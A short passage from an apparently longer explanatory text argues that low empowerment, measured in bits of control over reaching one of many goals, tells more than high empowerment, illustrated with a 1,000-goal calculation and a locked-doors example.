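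Even then, low empowerment is more informative than high empowerment. To be certain of reaching whichever of 1,000 mutually exclusive goals they choose, a person needs at least 9.97 bits. With only 1 bit, their average chance of reaching the chosen goal is at most about 17%, whatever the goals are. A large fall in empowerment is therefore a reasonable warning sign for someone who might want many different things. But a person who only ever wanted to enter room 1 loses nothing when the other three doors are locked.
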